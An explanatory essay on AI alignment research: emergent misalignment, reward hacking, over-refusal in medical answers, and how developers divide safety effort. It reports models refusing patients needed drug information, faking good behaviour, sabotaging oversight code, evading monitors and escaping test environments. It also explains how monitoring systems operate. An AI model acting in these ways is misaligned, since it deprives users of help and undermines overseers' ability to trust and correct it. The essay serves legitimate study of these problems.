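Training a model on one narrow subject can also change how it behaves on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then trained copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior. Every set of wrong answers led to malicious or unethical replies, while the correct answers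 did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), someone who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. Ordinary GPT-4o suggests freelance work and selling valuables, while a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice begins with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

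Another group that Wang and colleagues cite got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a fairly small model, while 99% of the model's answers were still coherent. The questions were chosen to reveal misalignment, so the 40% rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

In these experiments, training on a narrow subject changed the model's behavior broadly. A developer who trains a model on bad data for a rare situation could therefore also damage its replies to common messages, such as a user saying they are bored. The experiments also make it more plausible that good training on common requests improves replies to rare ones, because they show that training in one situation can affect behavior in another that seems to have little in common with it. They do not show that this improvement happens.

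Wang and colleagues looked for that connection inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active after training on wrong answers. Strengthening this feature in the original model caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the models trained on wrong answers made misaligned answers less common.

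Training a language model on bad car advice may also make it behave badly in other situations. One proposed explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. Bad car advice is more likely to come from a careless or malicious character than from a helpful one, so training on it would strengthen that character, along with its other habits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that features associated with a helpful assistant become weaker, and that reactivating some of them can restore good behavior. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the affected models also lose some of their ability to keep different characters distinct.

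This supports the idea of a shared disposition, though there seem to be several. Strengthening the "toxic persona" feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. A feature linked to sarcasm and satire could cause such errors. Models trained on bad code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

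How often models show a particular bad behavior can vary widely by subject. Jiang and colleagues tested whether 17 models would reverse a verdict to please the user. Across all the models, this happened in 39% of cases about education, 32% about relationships, 13% about health and 7% about the environment. They suggest that models keep their verdicts on widely shared norms but reverse them when a choice seems personal. A low rate of flattery on medical questions is therefore weak evidence that models won't flatter a user who asks about a quarrel with their spouse.

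### How robust the effect is

A real training set would not consist entirely of bad advice, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers (1,500 of 6,000) were wrong, but for code it appeared only when three-quarters were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with as few as 5% wrong answers, even though the 44 prompts still revealed no misalignment at that level. Looking inside a model could therefore give an earlier warning, at least for a problem that researchers already know how to recognize.

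The damage also seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all its misaligned answers. Retraining it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, showing that good answers in one subject improved behavior in others. But this model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice corrected the original fault less effectively than it suppressed the broader misbehavior.

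Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, dispute how quickly such repairs work. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made them similar in length, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used a different model and different data from Wang and colleagues, so this does not refute the earlier finding. But it shows that a model that appears to have learned better values may instead be responding to a superficial difference between good and bad examples.

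Rao and colleagues also tested the damaged models on a standard set of harmful requests. Their responses to these requests were largely unaffected, even though the models gave bad answers to innocent questions. Like the warmth experiment, this suggests that refusing dangerous requests depends partly on something other than general good behavior.

It is less clear whether ordinary human writing can make models misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

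By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did produce misalignment with human writing, using answers from an online chemistry forum. The format may explain the difference, because forum answers, unlike stories about villains, look like an assistant's replies. The lowest-rated answers did the most damage, but even the highest-rated ones made the model worse. Some of the harm may therefore come from a model losing its earlier safety training whenever it learns something new, even if the new examples contain nothing malicious.

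### Models that learn to cheat

Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, even though they don't deliberately train their products on bad car advice. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. If checkers don't notice the cheating, training makes it more common.

Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but on other tests it was more deceptive, made up more information and was more willing to sabotage human oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active. A developer relying on the 44 prompts would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had not affected anything else.

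Anthropic studied the problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that the company uses to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to fake good behavior and cooperate with malicious users, though it wasn't trained to do either. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

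The company then gave the model safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-style tests, but it continued to misbehave largely as before when it worked as an agent, which is the more dangerous situation. This is the clearest evidence against relying on training in common conversations to fix rare or unfamiliar behavior.

More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the broader misbehavior. This fits the explanation based on characters, because someone who cheats with permission is not necessarily dishonest. It also means that what a model learns from an example depends on what the instructions imply about that example.

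### Training on the sensitive conversations themselves

OpenAI directly targeted conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, analyzing the model's replies or rating their safety. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them to train the model and measure the results.

OpenAI estimated the improvement in real use and on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each kind. The last column below converts the test scores into a fall in the failure rate, so the two measures are easier to compare.

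| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor responses in real use | Acceptable responses on the hard test | Fall in failures on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The rise from 27% to 92% applies to these hard cases, not to average traffic. If OpenAI chose some of them because an earlier model had failed on them, a new model would probably do better even without special training, since some of the earlier failures would have been due to chance. The estimates from real use are less vulnerable to this problem, but they depend on software to find a few relevant messages among a great many.

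All these comparisons are with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025, only about two months before the new model. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. These reductions are smaller, but they do not contradict the other figures because the baseline was different and the judges were human.

Training may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The company also wrote the standards it used to judge the responses, and it did not report whether users were better off.

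Even with these reservations, the results suggest that general improvement had not been enough. The August model was a major new release, yet it failed on most of the hard conversations about severe mental illness, and two months of targeted work made a large difference. The results don't rule out a contribution from general training, because OpenAI also told its model to respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming baseless beliefs, which could affect many other conversations. To separate the effects of general and targeted training, OpenAI would have needed to train another copy of the model in everyday honesty for the same amount of time and test both copies on the same crises.

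Long conversations are a harder test because each reply gives the model another chance to fail. OpenAI built a set of long, difficult, realistic conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. What this means for users depends on whether the figure refers to whole conversations or individual replies. If 95% of conversations went well, 1 in 20 contained a failure. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of having no bad replies. In practice, failures probably cluster, since a model that has accepted a delusion is likely to build on it in later replies.

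### When caution reaches ordinary questions

Work on rare dangers can also make common answers worse by causing *over-refusal*, the tendency to refuse or answer vaguely when a request deserves a proper answer. If a developer trains a model to be careful with questions about drug doses because a few people might misuse the answers, a patient with a good reason to ask may also get less help.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested for this problem by giving six leading models 60 medical scenarios and scoring the 3,600 responses separately for what they got wrong and what they left out. Given identical clinical facts, a heavily safety-trained model would give a doctor a full schedule for gradually stopping benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, but refuse it to the patient who needed it. The refusal may be dangerous for the patient, since stopping these drugs suddenly can cause seizures.

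According to April figures on the project's website, Gringras found that models' answers to laypeople scored an average of 0.38 points worse for harmful omissions than their answers to doctors. The difference went in the same direction for all five models he could compare, but it fell to 0.27 points without a model that had also helped score the answers. Omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 overall, so the 0.38-point gap is about a quarter of that range. Harmful advice was much less of a problem, with four of the six models scoring below 0.5. Gringras set out his plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterward. His paper is a preprint, last revised in June 2026.

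In the legal article *Defensive AI*, Gringras blames the way companies train models to soften or withhold medical answers. This is plausible, and he points out that Claude Opus, which he calls the most safety-trained of the models, had the largest gap, at 0.65 points. But his experiment doesn't show why models withhold information, only that they do. They may also have learned from ordinary text that doctors discuss cases in more detail with each other than with patients. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions before and after its safety training.

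Withholding answers could do a lot of harm because so many people ask about health, 40 million a day according to an OpenAI figure that Gringras cites. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in a million of them would use a detailed answer to hurt somebody, and that a cautious model leaves out something useful for 1% of all users. Each day, the caution would block 40 dangerous answers and make 400,000 others less useful. It would be justified only if a dangerous answer did, on average, more than 10,000 times as much harm as leaving something useful out.

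Training a model only to be helpful can make it more dangerous to the people most at risk. For research, OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which it trained to answer every request and never trained to refuse harmful ones. Wang and colleagues found that this model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it, and that further training on harmless human-written examples made the problem worse.

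### Which improvements transfer

The evidence that training one behavior can worsen others is clearer than the evidence that it can improve them. Training models to be warmer in ordinary conversations made them less accurate on questions that were not in the training data, and training them on bad answers in one narrow subject led them to give malicious answers in others. Both results hold across several models, though the second, known as emergent misalignment, is sensitive to the format and length of the training examples.

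The evidence that good training spreads is weaker. Training on correct health advice repaired a model, but researchers had deliberately damaged that model shortly before by training it to write insecure code. Training models to respond coldly reduced errors in some cases but not in others. None of these experiments took a normal model, made it less flattering in everyday conversations, and then measured whether it responded better to someone with a delusion. Improvements would have to carry over in this way for a developer to rely on general training to handle rare situations.

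Safety training on rare requests may protect broader behavior from the effects of some kinds of later training but not others. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it. When they trained GPT-4o directly on examples of wrong answers, earlier safety training made no clear difference to how misaligned the model became.

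Researchers can predict some of this variation. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's internal response to a range of test questions before training it on bad advice. These measurements alone explained 20% to 50% of the differences in how safely the model answered the questions afterward. They also found that training changed the model's responses to two prompts in more similar ways if the model had represented the prompts similarly beforehand. A developer could use such measurements to guess which rare situations a round of training is likely to affect, but would still need to test those situations directly because at least half of the variation would remain unexplained.

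## How alignment effort should be divided

If better everyday behavior doesn't reliably protect people in rare situations, a developer has to decide how much work to put into each. A developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should compare how much harm one more unit of effort would avert in each kind of situation. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, instead recommends effort in proportion to each risk's expected harm. A developer following that rule could put too much work into a large problem that is almost impossible to reduce, and too little into a smaller one that is easy to reduce.

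### What one more team could prevent

In the hypothetical service described earlier, the expected harm per day is 50,000 units from ordinary errors, 30,000 from serious harms and 100,000 from the catastrophe. Suppose a year's work by one research team can cut ordinary errors by 10%, serious harms by 40%, or the probability of the catastrophe by 1%.

| Kind of harm (invented) | Expected units per day | Cut by one team | Units averted per day | Units averted if the catastrophe is 100 times likelier |
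|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Serious harms | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Catastrophe | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Working on serious harms is the best assignment for the first team, even though they are the smallest source of expected harm. The catastrophe is the largest source, but working on it is the worst assignment at the assumed rate. If the catastrophe were 100 times as likely, the ranking of assignments would reverse.

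The catastrophe would need to be only 12 times more likely for work on it to be worth as much as work on serious harms. The two would also be equal if a team could cut the catastrophe's probability by 12% instead of 1%, so the choice depends as much on how well the work would succeed as on how big the danger is.

Experience can rule out some of these possibilities. At 100 times the assumed rate, the service would have a catastrophe about every 100 days, which people would have noticed. At 12 times the rate, it would have one every 2.3 years on average, and there would still be an 11% chance of five years without any. Five years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence about a new model that can do things the old one couldn't.

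Each added team also usually averts less harm than the one before it. If each new team removes the same percentage of the remaining harm, the second team on serious harms averts only 7,200 units a day and the third 4,320. The best division of ten teams puts seven on ordinary errors, three on serious harms and none on the catastrophe, averting about 49,600 units a day. Dividing the teams in proportion to expected harm would put more than half of them on the catastrophe and avert about 35,300 units a day.

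So far the calculation assumes that work on one kind of harm leaves the others unchanged. To include transfer, let rᵢⱼ be the fraction by which a team working on harm i reduces harm j, and let Hⱼ be the expected harm of kind j. The team then averts

Aᵢ = Σ rᵢⱼ × Hⱼ

where the sum runs over every kind of harm. If a team working on ordinary errors also cut serious harms by 25%, it would avert 5,000 + 7,500 = 12,500 units, slightly more than a team working on serious harms directly. The break-even point is a cut of about 23%.

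Transfer can also be negative. If training against serious harms made the model so cautious that ordinary errors rose by 14%, the 12,000 units would fall to 5,000. The experiments on warmth, bad advice and over-refusal suggest that both positive and negative transfer occur, but nobody has measured these fractions for a real product.

### When average behavior is good enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano divides the alignment problem by how much harm a few decisions can do. In a low-stakes situation, a few decisions matter little by themselves, and what matters is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. He calls the high-stakes half of the problem "handling catastrophes".

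In a low-stakes setting, a developer doesn't have to anticipate every strange request. When users start asking for something new, the model may respond badly for a while, but the developer can train it on those requests and it will adapt. Because each mistake does little harm, the total harm done before the model adapts is also small.

Christiano makes this more precise by comparing the AI with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can train on the results. The goal is to keep the total shortfall within a constant multiple of

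ρ × k × √T

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the permitted total shortfall grows only tenfold, so the permitted average per decision falls to a tenth. The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

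Suppose the invented service can retrain its model every 30 days. If all 30 million conversations in that time contained an ordinary error, they would cause 30 million units of harm. A catastrophe in a single conversation would cause 1 billion units, about 33 times as much. Retraining afterward would be too late to prevent that harm, so good average performance is not enough.

Even when the stakes are low, the developer still has to train toward the right goal, and Christiano thinks finding that goal is the main remaining difficulty. One commenter on his post argues that existing techniques are good enough to consider this half of the problem solved, but that seems too optimistic. Most of GPT-4o's flattering replies were low-stakes, and OpenAI had plenty of data about how users reacted. But training on that data rewarded flattery, so retraining more often would have made the model worse faster.

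The distinction is also less clear for harms that are small but slow to notice, because the delay k has to include the time before anyone realizes that something is wrong. At 50,000 units of harm a day, a problem that the developer corrects after three days causes 150,000 units, but one that goes unnoticed for five years causes about 91 million. If people are gradually losing a skill, or trusting an assistant more than they should, it may take more than five years for anyone to notice.

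Correcting the model doesn't necessarily repair the damage. A less flattering assistant gives better advice next month, but it doesn't restore a friendship that someone ended last year because of bad advice. A fatal error about a painkiller is irreversible for the person who dies, yet it barely changes the average, and few people would say they care little about it.

Christiano thinks low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen slowly, he thinks AI could do enormous damage if people didn't understand what it was doing. The situation would deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". This resembles gradual disempowerment, in which no single decision looks worth stopping. Retraining would help only if people recognized the trend while they still had the power to reverse it.

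Sudden harms can go unnoticed too, and a developer can't retrain in response to an attack it doesn't know about. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the first of Anthropic's break-ins happened in April 2026, and the company did not detect it for about three months.

### Who else would fix it

The value of a team's work also depends on what would happen without it. If customer complaints would have led the company to fix four-fifths of the same ordinary errors anyway, the team averts 1,000 units a day instead of 5,000, which is no more than it would avert by working on the catastrophe.

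Customers complain about broken code, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. But the experiments on flattery suggest that customers often prefer an assistant that approves of them, so a company that makes its assistant blunter may lose users to a competitor. GPT-4o's flattery was blatant enough for people to notice, but a milder version might have been good for business. A safety team therefore probably adds most by working on everyday harms caused by behavior that users like.

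Profit alone gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the victims are outsiders. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to the world, but at most $0.5 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $1 billion, a company that cares only about profit won't take it.

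The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw a similar mismatch across AI risks. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a form of moral hazard, in which the people best able to reduce a risk are not the ones who suffer from it. That applies to everyday harm too, but a user can at least stop using a chatbot, which would not protect someone living near the target of a chemical attack.

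Grave harms to individual users fall somewhere in between. Families can sue, which gives companies a reason to act even when it is hard to prove that the AI caused the harm. Companies don't have this incentive to reduce minor harms, such as a wasted hour or a slightly inflated opinion of oneself, because people don't sue over them.

Competition can also weaken a company's reasons to guard against disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company prepares for severe harm, allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that it would announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The policy has some logic, because withholding a capability prevents little harm if criminals can get it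 elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release could lower everybody's standards, and conditions like OpenAI's would only slow the decline.

### Remedies other than training

Training changes how a model tends to behave, so it is the natural remedy for flattery and wrong answers. For other harms, it may be better for a developer to limit what the model can access, monitor what it does, choose who may use it, or wait.

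Product limits are often the safeguards that take the least effort. OpenAI's break reminders and crisis hotline referrals work even when the model misjudges a conversation, though a user can ignore them. Caps on what an AI agent can spend or access are harder to get around.

Monitoring lets a developer step in before a failure does damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

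OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, although the figure varies a lot. At the same ratio, checking all activity on a public service would raise running costs by a fifth, while checking only the riskiest 5% would raise them by about 1%. Selective checking would be good value if the danger were concentrated in agents with access to sensitive systems, but less useful if dangerous conversations looked like all the others.

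Monitoring also works best when misbehavior crosses a clear line, as breaking into another company's server does and repeatedly agreeing with a user does not. If a developer punishes a model in training whenever a monitor flags its behavior, the model may learn to evade detection rather than stop misbehaving. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training tasks, it modified the system to avoid encouraging such evasion.

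Restricting access helps against rare, malicious users. If one user in a million wants to attack a power grid, a company can offer the relevant abilities only to people it has checked. Checking users does nothing about flattery, because honest users are just as easy to flatter. Restrictions also keep these abilities from defenders who fail the check or never apply.

Delaying a release gives developers more time for all the other remedies. But it also postpones the new model's benefits and leaves users with an older model that may give worse medical advice or flatter them more. A delay therefore makes most sense when the new model could cause irreversible harm and the developer expects to learn how to prevent it within a reasonable time.

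### How developers and regulators set priorities

OpenAI's documents show how much the division of effort depends on definitions. The company gives a dangerous capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable and potentially severe. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have done the same thing with older tools, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

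In April 2025, these criteria left three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Persuasion had been a category in the previous version, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't meet the criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

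Critics objected. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk, and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a response on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for not even making persuasion a "Research Category", its label for risks it studies but can't yet assess properly. It argues that covering persuasion was a strength of the original framework, because other companies' frameworks left it out.

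The change affects what can stop a launch. Under the framework, OpenAI must not release a model that is highly capable in a tracked category until its safeguards are good enough, and the framework now has no such rule for persuasion. The change doesn't show how many people OpenAI assigned to persuasion, since the company was still working on it. The criteria also make it hard for any gradual harm to qualify for tracking. A slow loss of human influence might count as irremediable, but it would probably not count as measurable.

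In October 2025, OpenAI gave more attention to another harm that grows out of ordinary conversation. It already ran baseline safety tests on suicide and self-harm, and it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models.

Regulation brought manipulation back onto a list of severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, including California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The framework covers four kinds of systemic risk, including harmful manipulation.

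| OpenAI's priorities | What they cover | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Baseline tests, October 2025 | Suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance, other mental health emergencies | No figure given |
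| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |

The new category, harmful manipulation, covers things like influence operations and election interference, but would not normally include an assistant telling someone their novel is brilliant. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It defines three levels of danger for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, which it thinks companies can address better by watching for misuse after release than by testing models beforehand.

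The threshold of 50 deaths also applies only to a "single incident". An attack that killed 60 people would pass it, but 60 separate deaths after bad medical advice would not.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved effort toward preventing damage by their own agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold as of August 18. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many projects involving its new Astra model were also stopped until they met a tougher security standard. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the first of its models to reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework. A model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

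Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, taken some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features.

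The staff move started in April, as Fortune (2026) also reports, so it was not a response to the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Most of the teams had met their goals by early summer. Anthropic says it acted because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for attackers and its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. The move is therefore a better example of planning for a rare disaster than the pauses, which came after something had gone wrong.

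If the 150 engineers spent an average of three months on these measures, their work alone came to more than 37 years of labor. By comparison, OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery mainly by withdrawing one update and adding tests. The pauses show that evidence of agents attacking real targets can outweigh a product schedule. They don't show how either company divides its effort overall, because neither said in its post how many people work on honesty or medical accuracy.

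### Tail first, head first or both

A developer who puts rare disasters first can argue from uncertainty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe in the invented service is as unlikely as assumed, and a 10% chance that it is 100 times as likely. A team working on it prevents 10,900 units a day on average (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100,000). Of ten teams, one should work on serious harms and nine on the catastrophe, even though the low estimate is probably right. The developer can also argue that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no chance to recover, and that the market won't pay for enough protection. OpenAI accepts part of this argument when it says that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

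The 1% is the weak point, because a team working on a disaster that has never happened can't observe whether it has made the disaster less likely. If the team's methods don't work, it averts nothing at any of these probabilities. The result is also sensitive to the guess about the higher rate. If the chance of that rate were 4% instead of 10%, the first team on the catastrophe would avert slightly less harm than the first team on ordinary errors.

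The best argument for working on everyday behavior first is that it gives developers feedback. Suppose only one approach in five works. A team that can measure flattery can try each approach for three months, drop it if nothing changes, and find one that works after 15 months on average. A team that can't measure its success may stay with its first idea, which has an 80% chance of failing. Everyday work also helps people who are known to exist, and much of it falls on the low-stakes side of Christiano's division, where repeated correction can succeed. But a developer who works only on problems that give feedback will neglect the others, including slow social harms and sudden disasters.

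A mixed policy makes the most sense if developers match remedies to harms instead of choosing one harm to work on. Training can reduce flattery and errors, while isolation, monitoring and restricted access can limit the damage from failures that training missed. These jobs need partly different people, so they compete less than in the example with ten identical teams. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows this pattern. It describes isolating models during research, then testing and monitoring them during internal use, and then protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

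Some work may also reduce both everyday and rare harms. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. If that result holds more widely, fixing badly designed training tasks would be a good use of effort, because such tasks can produce both everyday cheating and rare attacks. OpenAI hopes for a broader benefit from its model guidelines, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care, partly to help models act well in unfamiliar situations, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the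 guidelines.

A policy of mixed effort needs a rule for when to move people, because "mixed" can describe almost any division, including one with 99 teams on everyday errors and one on catastrophes. A developer could put most of its effort where it can measure progress, keep a fixed minimum on preventing disasters, and commit in advance to moving more people to that work when a model passes a set capability level. OpenAI's thresholds and Anthropic's decision in April both resemble this. The rule fails if the tests miss the capability, so the minimum has to be large enough to be useful without a warning.
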